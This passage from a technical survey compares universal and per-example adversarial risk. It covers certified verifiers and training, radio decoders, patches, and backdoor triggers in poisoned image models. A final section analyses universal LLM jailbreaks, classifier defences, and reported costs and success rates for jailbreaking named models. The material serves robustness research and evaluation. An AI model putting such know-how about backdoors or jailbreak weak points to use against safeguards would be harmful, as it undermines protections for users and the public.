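The per-example certificate is 0%, because each bound falls to −0.6 somewhere in S. A better per-example verifier wouldn't help, since an attacker who can choose a perturbation for each input can make both answers wrong. The shared certificate is 50%, because no single δ makes both bounds zero or negative. The first is zero or negative only when δ ≤ −0.4, and the second only when δ ≥ 0.4. This certificate is exact, because a shift of −1 causes one error.

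### Measured gains

Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of certificate on small networks, using three random samples of 100 images for each result.

| Network and training | Budget | Per-example | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, ordinary | 4/255 | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| MNIST, four-layer, ordinary | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| MNIST, four-layer, adversarial | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| MNIST, large, ordinary | 8/255 | 0% | 0% |
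| CIFAR-10, smaller ResNet, adversarial | 1/255 | 43.3% | 46.3% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller ResNet, adversarial | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger ResNet, adversarial | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

The largest gain is 12.7 percentage points. At small budgets there is little to gain, because most images can already be certified individually. On larger networks and at larger budgets, the linear bounds can become so loose that neither method proves anything. The CIFAR-10 budgets are well below the 10/255 that most universal attacks use.

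### Choosing the lines for all images together

The slope α in step 2 can be any value from 0 to 1, and the best value for one example may be a poor one for the group. In the case above, the bound at x = 3 is −0.2 + α(0.6 + δ), and its lowest value over S is −0.2 − 0.4α. Optimizing the slope for this example alone therefore gives α = 0 and a bound of −0.2 for every δ. The same happens at x = −3. Both bounds are then negative for every δ, so the shared certificate falls from 50% to 0%.

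Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, adjust the slopes jointly. Their verifier, RACoon, takes a weighted average of the bounds for a group of images, with non-negative weights λ_i that add up to 1. If the average is positive for every δ in S, at least one of the bounds is positive for each δ, so no perturbation can make the network wrong on the whole group. For an ℓ_∞ budget and one bound per image, the lowest value of the average is

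Σ_i λ_i b_i − ε Σ_c | Σ_i λ_i a_i[c] |

where a_i[c] is the coefficient of coordinate c in the bound for image i. Coefficients with opposite signs cancel inside the absolute value, which can't happen when each bound has its own worst δ. In the two-example case, equal weights and α = 1 give 0.4 − |½ − ½| = 0.4, which proves that no shift causes both errors. RACoon raises this value by gradient steps on the slopes and weights. Stopping early is safe, because every permitted choice of slopes and weights gives a valid bound.

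A sample of 20 images contains over a million groups, so RACoon checks only a few. It sets aside the images that already have a per-example proof, selects up to about ten whose proofs came closest to succeeding, and adjusts the slopes for small groups of them. It then uses the resulting bounds in a mixed-integer program like Zeng's.

The table shows certified accuracy, averaged over ten random samples of 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 images. The MNIST budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1. The certified training methods make a network easier to verify.

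| Network and training | Budget | Per-example | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, certified (COLT) | 0.15 | 69.0% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
| CIFAR-10, certified (IBP) | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

RACoon took less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and less than 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images. It was more precise on every network tested, and the gains were largest on networks with certified training. In a related test, the same distortion affected every image in a string of 20 handwritten binary digits. For one network, RACoon lowered the proven maximum number of misread digits from 11 to 3.

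Some of this gain may come from adjusting the slopes at all, rather than from adjusting them jointly, since the other two methods in the table use fixed slopes. Another test, on four networks, isolates the effect of joint adjustment. For a pair of images on each network, adjusting the slopes jointly ruled out a common perturbation, which adjusting them separately failed to do.

The per-example column also understates what per-example verification can do. Complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by whether each uncertain ReLU is on or off and bounds each case separately. Given enough time, they prove or disprove robustness for every image, though the time can grow exponentially with network size. Banerjee and Singh leave combining RACoon with branch and bound to future work, and say that RACoon doesn't scale to networks trained on ImageNet.

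RaVeN, another verifier from 2024, also links the network's runs at both the input and the hidden layers. Xu and Singh list RaVeN and RACoon as more precise than Zeng's method, but they give no figures for RaVeN and use RACoon in their own tests.

### Training networks to be certifiable

Certified training puts a proven bound into the training loss. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), starts with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for every input value and computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. It then calculates the loss using the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on the other classes' scores, so the result is an upper bound on the worst per-example loss.

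The intervals widen with each layer, so the loss computed from them greatly overestimates the worst-case loss, and training on it lowers accuracy. Linear bounds are tighter but have given worse results in training, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes to the smoother loss that intervals provide. SABR reduces the overestimate by finding an adversarial perturbation with PGD and propagating only a small box of radius τ around it, instead of the whole of S.

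Xu and Singh adapted this idea to universal attacks in a method called CITRUS, which rests on their series of upper bounds from the previous section. They call a perturbation k-common if it causes errors on at least k inputs. If E(k) is the average worst loss over the k-common perturbations, and the worst universal perturbation causes k* errors, their Theorem 1 gives

R_uni ≤ E(k*) ≤ E(k* − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(1)

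The first inequality holds because the worst universal perturbation is k*-common, so its loss on each input is at most the highest loss on that input from any k*-common perturbation. The others hold because every k-common perturbation is also (k − 1)-common, so lowering k can only add perturbations to the list. Under the 0–1 loss, E(1) equals R_adv.

CITRUS uses k = 2. A perturbation that causes errors on two images in a batch must cause one on some image other than x_i. The perturbations that work on the other images therefore include all the 2-common ones, and training on x_i can leave out the perturbations that work only on x_i. This gives the loss

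L_CITRUS(x_i) = Σ over j ≠ i of L_IBP(x_i + v_j, y_i, τ)

where v_j is a perturbation that PGD finds for image j, and L_IBP is the interval loss on a box of radius τ. The search keeps v_j within a budget of ε − τ so that the box stays inside S.

With the usual batch of five, each image is paired with the four boxes made for the other images. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, adding the image's own box lowered accuracy without an attack from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.9% to 40.1%. Training at this budget took about 20 hours, compared with four for SABR, and the time grows with the square of the batch size.

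### Where the training loss stops being a bound

The bound with k = 2 holds only if the worst perturbation causes at least two errors, and in the two-example case it causes only one. The perturbation for x = −3 is a shift of about +1, which moves x = 3 to 4, where the network is correct with high confidence. The network classifies each example correctly under the other's perturbation, so the CITRUS loss is low even though a shared shift causes errors on half the inputs.

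Xu and Singh argue that training has essentially succeeded if k* is 1, because no perturbation affects more than one input. That is reasonable for a whole dataset, but CITRUS applies it to batches of five, where one error is already a 20% error rate.

The small boxes leave a second gap because they cover only perturbations within τ of one that PGD has found. Other harmful perturbations may lie elsewhere in S. Larger boxes tended to raise certified accuracy but reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

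A low CITRUS training loss therefore does not certify the network. The certified accuracies below are still valid because they come from a verifier that checks the trained network over all of S.

### Results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Xu and Singh compared CITRUS with adversarial training and with certified training against per-example attacks. TAPS, in the table below, uses intervals for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest.

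| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy, sets of five |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| SABR | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TAPS | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |
| Adversarial, per-example | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, universal | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Adversarial, class-wise universal | 94.9% | 1.5% |

CITRUS has 1.7 points lower certified accuracy than SABR but higher accuracy without an attack. That is a good trade-off for most users whose only threat is a universal attacker. CITRUS scored highest on both measures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MNIST at 0.3 and TinyImageNet at 1/255.

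All the certified methods produce much less accurate networks than adversarial training does. The networks they certify at this budget misclassify more than a third of unperturbed images.

### What a low certified accuracy means

The 1.5% for class-wise training is only the accuracy that the verifier could prove, so it doesn't show that an attack causing 98.5% errors exists. Benz and colleagues' own class-wise network kept 94.8% accuracy under attack at the same budget, so the true accuracy could be almost anywhere between the two figures.

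Zeng's results contain an even wider gap. One ordinarily trained network had a certified accuracy of 0.3% at 16/255, while the strongest of three universal attacks lowered its accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.6%. An IBP-trained network had a certified accuracy of 95.7% and also lost almost nothing under attack. The certificates differ by 95 points mainly because one network is much easier to verify. (Zeng and colleagues label the dataset CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy of 99% is implausibly high for it, so these figures are safer as an illustration than as CIFAR-10 results.)

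Complete verifiers have the same difficulty in practice. De Palma tested a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained with per-example adversarial training and kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Branch and bound, given up to ten minutes per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first 500 test images.

Using groups of five also makes the limit looser. Xu and Singh split the test set into these groups, prove a minimum number of correct answers for each under a perturbation shared within the group, and average the results. This average is the certified counterpart of heap risk with s = 5, so it is a valid lower limit on accuracy under a single perturbation for the whole test set.

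Heap risk can be far above R_uni when groups are this small. For model B, the earlier example that reads one indexed coordinate out of ten, the heap risk at s = 5 is 28.8%, while R_uni is 5%. A perfect verifier on sets of five would therefore certify about 71% accuracy for a model whose accuracy under any universal perturbation is at least 95%. Larger sets would tighten the limit but make the mixed-integer program harder to solve. Shared certificates are comparable only at the same group size, and Zeng's tables use 100 images while RACoon's use 10 or 20.

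### Certified training in 2026

Recent methods for per-example certified training combine a loss from an adversarial attack, which underestimates the worst case, with a loss from interval bounds, which overestimates it. Two methods from 2026 add a "teacher", a network with ordinary adversarial training that is accurate but almost impossible to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, introduced in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the new network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones.

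These networks' certified accuracies are per-example. A per-example proof remains valid for a group of any size, so the figures are minimums for sets of five, though they don't measure how much better the networks would do on those sets. If a network's per-example figure is above CITRUS's figure for sets of five, that network has the stronger universal guarantee on the test set.

| Dataset and budget | CITRUS, no attack | CITRUS, certified (sets of five) | AD-CERT, no attack | AD-CERT, certified (per-example) |
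|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT does better than CITRUS on both measures, even though its certificate covers a stronger attacker. CC-Dist also does better, with 43.8% accuracy without an attack and 27.9% certified accuracy. SortNet's design limits how much any change in the input can change the output. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its per-example certified accuracy is 40.4%, slightly above CITRUS's, but its accuracy without an attack is only 54.8%.

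CITRUS still has a clear advantage in ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its certified figures might also rise with a better verifier, since RACoon is incomplete, while Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which is complete. A developer who needs a universal certificate could therefore start with the best per-example method, run a complete verifier on each image, and use a shared-perturbation verifier only on the images that the first verifier could not certify. CITRUS is worth its longer training time when this approach lowers ordinary accuracy too much.

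Standard tools are only beginning to support proofs about a single perturbation shared across inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the field's old file format couldn't express properties involving several runs of the same network. A universal certificate requires such properties. A more expressive format came out in 2026, and every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in it.

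The competition results also give reason not to rely on a certificate from a single program. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Rounding is another risk, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision. Using a second verifier and adding a small safety margin to each bound reduce both risks. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require verifiers to produce a proof whenever they report that a property holds.

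## Signals, prompts, patches and backdoor triggers

The certificates above apply to attackers who add a vector δ to the input. Other attackers cover part of a picture with a patch, warp its pixels, or put extra text around a request to a language model. The definitions of risk extend to all these attacks if the attacker chooses a transformation instead of a vector.

### The general form

Let T be a family of transformations t, each of which turns any input into another input. The two risks become:

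R_uni(θ, T) = sup over t in T of E[ L(θ, t(x), y) ]

R_adv(θ, T) = E[ sup over t in T of L(θ, t(x), y) ]

Adding a vector is the special case t(x) = x + δ. The direct proof that R_uni ≤ R_adv does not use addition, so it applies here unchanged. The bound R_exp ≤ R_uni requires T to include the identity transformation.

The inequality applies only when both attackers choose from the same family of perturbations. A universal patch can do more damage than a per-example attack with a small ℓ_∞ budget, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, because a patch isn't one of the per-example attacker's options.

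### When the allowed changes depend on the input

A pixel value of 250 can't rise by 10 when the maximum is 255. The usual solution is to add δ and then clip the result to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping becomes part of t, so the actual change differs between pictures although the rule is the same. The ordering holds if the per-example attacker's pictures are clipped in the same way. An alternative is to allow only those δ that keep every picture within the limits, but this rules out any change to a pixel that is black in one picture and white in another.

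Tabular data need a similar rule, because a change such as "one fewer open debt" can't be applied to a loan applicant who has none. An evaluator could leave such records unchanged, and the ordering would again hold if both attackers followed this rule.

Suppose each input x has its own set S(x) of allowed changes. If the universal attacker's rule stays within S(x) for every x, the per-example attacker can always copy it, so R_uni ≤ R_adv. The inequality can fail if the universal attacker's budget is based on an average. Take two equally likely inputs at 1 and 3, both labelled "positive", a classifier that outputs the sign, and a per-example budget of 60% of each input's size. Neither input can reach zero, so R_adv = 0. A universal attacker with a budget of 60% of the average size, which is 2, can shift both inputs down by 1.2. This makes the first input negative and gives an error rate of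 50%.

Radio signals vary in strength, so comparing universal and per-example attacks on them depends on how the perturbation budget is set. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* bases the universal budget on the average norm of the training signals. A per-example attack would need the same fixed budget for a fair comparison.

### Channel decoders

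A radio transmitter protects a message by adding redundant bits, and a decoder uses them to recover the message from the noisy signal. Lei and colleagues attacked CrossMPT, a neural decoder, on a code called LDPC(49,24), which turns 24 message bits into 49 transmitted ones. Each bit travels as +1 or −1, and the channel adds Gaussian noise. A frame (one block of 49 bits) counts as an error if any bit comes out wrong. The results at a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 decibels are:

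| Attack | One error in | Error rate | Corresponding risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 frames | 0.002% | R_exp |
| Random vector | 9,800 | 0.010% | none of the three |
| Universal, gradient search | 640 | 0.16% | lower bound on R_uni |
| Universal, principal component | 340 | 0.29% | better lower bound on R_uni |
| Per-example PGD | 26 | 3.8% | lower bound on R_adv |

The measured per-example risk is about 13 times the higher of the two universal figures. A likely reason is that, in a linear code like this one, each position is 0 in half of the codewords and 1 in the other half (unless it is always 0). A fixed shift at that position therefore pushes half of the codewords towards an error and the other half away from one, as in the example with two normal distributions.

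The second universal search avoids some of this cancellation because it averages squares, which can't be negative. It computes a gradient q_i for each frame and takes the direction δ with the highest average of (δ·q_i)², which is the first principal component of the gradients. Lei and colleagues prove that this direction is optimal for a simplified problem in which each frame has its own step length and sign along the shared direction. A universal attacker must use the same step length and sign for every frame, so the proof doesn't show that the direction is optimal for R_uni.

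**The stated budget can't be right for the universal attacks.** Lei and colleagues limit the norm of δ to 0.001 times that of the received signal, which is about 0.008 here. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.51 in every position, so such a small fixed shift is almost lost in it. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and an ℓ_2 budget of ε, the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics implies that every decoder satisfies

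R_uni ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(R_exp) + ε/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Starting from one error in 50,000 frames, the limit is one in about 47,000. Letting the length of δ follow each signal's norm barely changes this. Even the random vector's published error rate is far above the limit, and reaching one error in 640 would take a fixed shift of at least 7% of the signal's norm.

Elsewhere, Lei and colleagues describe the budget as a thousandth of the signal's energy. Energy is the square of the norm, so this reading allows a larger shift, but it still limits the error rate to about one in 6,700. Sampling error can't explain the difference either, because a million test frames would contain about 20 errors without an attack, with a 95% range of roughly 12 to 31. Either the attacks used a larger budget than stated, or they entered the decoder somewhere other than the channel output. The ranking of the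 attacks may still be right if they all had the same budget. But the results don't show that a universal perturbation of a thousandth of the signal's norm can do this much damage.

The inequality gives a certificate for any decoder on a channel with known Gaussian noise. For errors this rare, it is far more informative than the earlier finite-sample bound, whose margin for a million frames is about 0.15 percentage points. It doesn't bound R_adv, because the per-example attacker sees the noise before choosing δ.

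Lei and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one neural decoder, ECCT, work on other decoders. On a longer code, the universal perturbation raised CrossMPT's error rate from one in 17,000 to one in 880. The error rate of sum-product, a traditional decoding algorithm, rose only from one in 15,000 to one in 11,000. This is weak evidence that sum-product is robust, because the perturbation was made for ECCT. ECCT's own error rate under universal attack on this code is uncertain, because it is one in 200 in the main results but one in 800 in the transfer results.

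### Jamming and rejected signals

A per-example jammer has to decode a signal and transmit a matching perturbation almost instantly, whereas a universal jammer can prepare one in advance. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* tests a defence for receivers that identify a signal's modulation type. A second classifier scores the signal using the network's internal features, and the system rejects the signal if the highest score is below a threshold. The threshold is set to reject 10% of the unperturbed signals that the system would otherwise classify correctly.

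The researchers made each perturbation from 50 signals, tested it on 5,490 others, and averaged the results over ten trials. When the perturbation had the same power as the noise, and a norm about 30% of the average signal norm, the defended system was almost 20 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network.

When a system can reject signals, the loss must include a value for rejection as well as for correct and wrong labels. In this test, an attack succeeds only if the system accepts a wrong label. A jammer who only wants to stop the receiver from working would succeed equally well with a rejection, so an evaluation against that jammer should count rejected signals as errors and repeat the search with the new loss.

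### Patches

A patch replaces a small part of a picture and may change those pixels by any amount. Pérolat and colleagues, who also used fictitious play against patches, draw a random position, angle and size for each picture and then overlay the same patch p. If ω stands for the placement and A(x, p, ω) for the resulting picture, the universal risk is

R_uni = sup over p of E[ L(θ, A(x, p, ω), y) ]

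with the average taken over pictures and placements together. The matching per-example attacker designs a patch for each picture but doesn't know the placement. An attacker who also knows or chooses the placement is stronger still.

Averaging a patch's error rate over placements is appropriate when the attacker can't control where the patch will appear in the picture, but it can badly understate the danger if the attacker can choose the position. Suppose a patch causes errors on 90% of pictures in a tenth of the possible positions and on 5% elsewhere. Its average error rate is 13.5%, but an attacker who can choose the position gets 90%. An evaluation should therefore report the worst placement as well as the average, using separate pictures to find that placement and to measure its error rate.

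The evaluator also needs a plain patch of the same size as a control, because covering part of a picture can cause errors whatever the patch looks like. The usual confidence margins apply to the average even with one random placement per test picture. More placements make the estimate steadier but don't count as extra pictures.

### Backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the training data or process so that the model outputs a target label when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, and behaves normally otherwise. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines backdoor risk as the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns the target label when the trigger is present.

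If the trigger is a fixed vector Δ in S, it is one of the universal attacker's options, and every success is an error. Wei and colleagues therefore obtain

backdoor risk ≤ R_uni ≤ R_adv

with all three measured under the 0–1 loss on inputs from outside the target class. Over the whole distribution, R_uni is at least the trigger's success rate times the share of inputs outside that class. One trigger in their tests, a wave pattern added to CIFAR-10 images, succeeded 98.3% of the time. With ten equally common classes, the poisoned model's universal risk is at least 88.4% for any S that contains this trigger.

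The inequality also implies that if R_uni is at most 10% and the target class makes up a tenth of the data, no fixed trigger in S can succeed on more than about 11% of the other inputs. The certificates described earlier therefore limit the success rate of triggers in S, including ones the defender has never seen.

To repair a poisoned model, Wei and colleagues search for perturbed images that the original and repaired models both give the same wrong label. A trigger that worked on the original model and still works must produce such images, so the repair can ignore many other adversarial examples. Their method, SAU, makes a separate perturbation for each image. They compare it with I-BAU, which looks for universal perturbations and trains the model to resist them. Both methods had 5% of the clean training data. The table shows how often each trigger succeeded on CIFAR-10:

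| Trigger | No repair | I-BAU (universal) | SAU (per-example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blocks in a corner | 95.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Added wave pattern | 98.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Picture blended into each image | 99.9% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Different pattern for each image | 98.3% | 63.4% | 1.3% |

I-BAU did worst on the trigger that varies between images, as the definitions suggest. But the type of trigger doesn't fully explain the results. On TinyImageNet, the fixed corner trigger still had a success rate of 98.3% after I-BAU, compared with 0.5% after SAU.

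All these guarantees depend on S containing the trigger. SAU searched within an ℓ_∞ budget of 0.2, for pixel values between 0 and 1. It removed a warping trigger on CIFAR-10, where the average change had a norm of 0.172, but failed on TinyImageNet, where the norm was 0.348. White corner blocks can change dark pixels by far more than 0.2, so the inequality doesn't guarantee SAU's empirical success against them. A fixed warp is universal in the general sense, because one transformation applies to every image, but no single added vector can represent it.

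### Prompts

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help it would normally refuse. It is universal if one fixed text works across many requests. Let c(u, r) be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to request r when the attacker adds text u. Then R_uni is the highest average of c(u, r) over requests that the attacker can reach with a single u, and R_adv is the average when the attacker can choose the best u for each request. R_uni is at most R_adv if both attackers may use the same texts and the same number of attempts.

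With images, D represents the inputs the classifier will encounter in use. Here the attacker chooses the requests, so there is no natural distribution, and the average depends on which requests the evaluator lists. A text that works on two of eight requests has a 25% success rate, but it is enough for an attacker who wants only those two. Confidence margins for random samples don't apply to a hand-picked list.

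Some evaluations replace the average with a stricter test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence against universal jailbreaks in which one classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's output. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improve this defence by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target queries in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

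This is good evidence that no single attack covers the whole list, which matters when a harmful project needs every step. But R_uni could still have been high, because a text that worked on seven of the eight queries would fail the test despite an average success rate of 87.5%. Different texts might even have worked on different queries and together covered all eight. Reporting the highest number of queries on which any one text worked would let readers calculate both measures.

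The other difference from images is that a single success may matter more than the average. Earlier, capping the loss stopped one extreme error from outweighing 60 mild ones. For dangerous requests, a cap could hide the result that an evaluator needs to know about. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up scores for how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many distinct tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools gets the lowest rating, however universal it is. Reviewers can raise the rating for one sufficiently severe output, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

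The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

Text has no obvious equivalent of a norm, so some evaluators measure the attacker's effort instead. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates what it would cost to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could be jailbroken for under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, which measures time, could bypass every system it tried, but Computer Weekly reports that its testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak on newer models, up from minutes on older ones. These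 figures, like the measured values of ε_uni, are upper bounds on what an attacker needs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages over attempts, so they don't measure R_uni. A 5.7% average could come from many attacks that each work occasionally, or from a few that work on every request. Attackers can also retry. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 69% at the higher rate and 25% at the lower one.
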